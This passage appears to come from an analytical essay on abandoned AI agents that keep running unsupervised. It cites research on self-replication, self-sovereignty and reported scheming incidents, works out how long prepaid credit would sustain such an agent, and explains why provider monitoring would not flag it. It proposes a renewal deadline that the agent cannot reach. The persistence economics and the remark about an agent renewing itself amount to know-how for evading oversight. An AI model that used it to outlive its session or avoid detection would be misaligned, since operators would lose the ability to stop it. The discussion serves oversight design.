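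This agent needs none of the four capabilities in *RepliBench*. Its provider supplies the model, so it doesn't have to obtain any weights. It already has a computer and a source of money, and it persists because nobody is checking on it. It is still at the lowest of the four levels on the scale that Qu and colleagues use. Stopping an agent at that level is "trivial" because someone only has to end its process or withdraw its credentials.

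The objection about earnings doesn't apply to it either, because an agent with prepaid credit doesn't need to earn money to keep running. Suzuki Shoten expected to pay about three cents a day for an OpenClaw heartbeat. At that price, $50 of credit would last more than four years if the provider let it remain valid that long, and cheaper models would make it last longer. Poor reliability wouldn't shorten that time, since an agent that makes more mistakes will run for just as long.

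A provider could cut the agent off, but would first need a reason to. An account that pays its bills and makes 48 small requests a day looks like an ordinary customer's. Bollinger and colleagues say that so many legitimate programs now call the large models that traffic volume alone is a poor signal. One of their interviewees expected cases in which "AI just did things, and humans allowed them to do that" out of laziness.

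Nobody seems to have documented an agent that kept working for months after its operator forgot about it. MJ Rathbun comes closest, but its operator was still sending it short replies. Qu and colleagues call Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete, partial forms of self-sovereignty, but don't suggest that anyone abandoned them. Bollinger and colleagues describe a collection of 698 incidents of apparent scheming, drawn from more than 183,000 conversations users shared, but say these aren't evidence of AI operating by itself in the wild.

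The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that abandoned agents are rare, because users share conversations they have read, and nobody reads a forgotten agent's work. If an agent runs on private hardware, outsiders may learn of it only when someone it has contacted complains. Most forgotten agents probably do nothing more harmful than summarise unread mail, so nobody has a reason to complain about them.

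An operator could reverse the default by setting the harness to shut the agent down unless a person renews it every 30 days. If she lost interest at a random point in that period, the agent would continue for another 15 days on average and run 720 times, instead of the 10,000 in the earlier example. The renewal control would have to be somewhere the agent can't reach, or the agent could renew itself. The time limit would also stop an agent that was paying someone's rent while they were in hospital, so the harness should warn a second person before the deadline.
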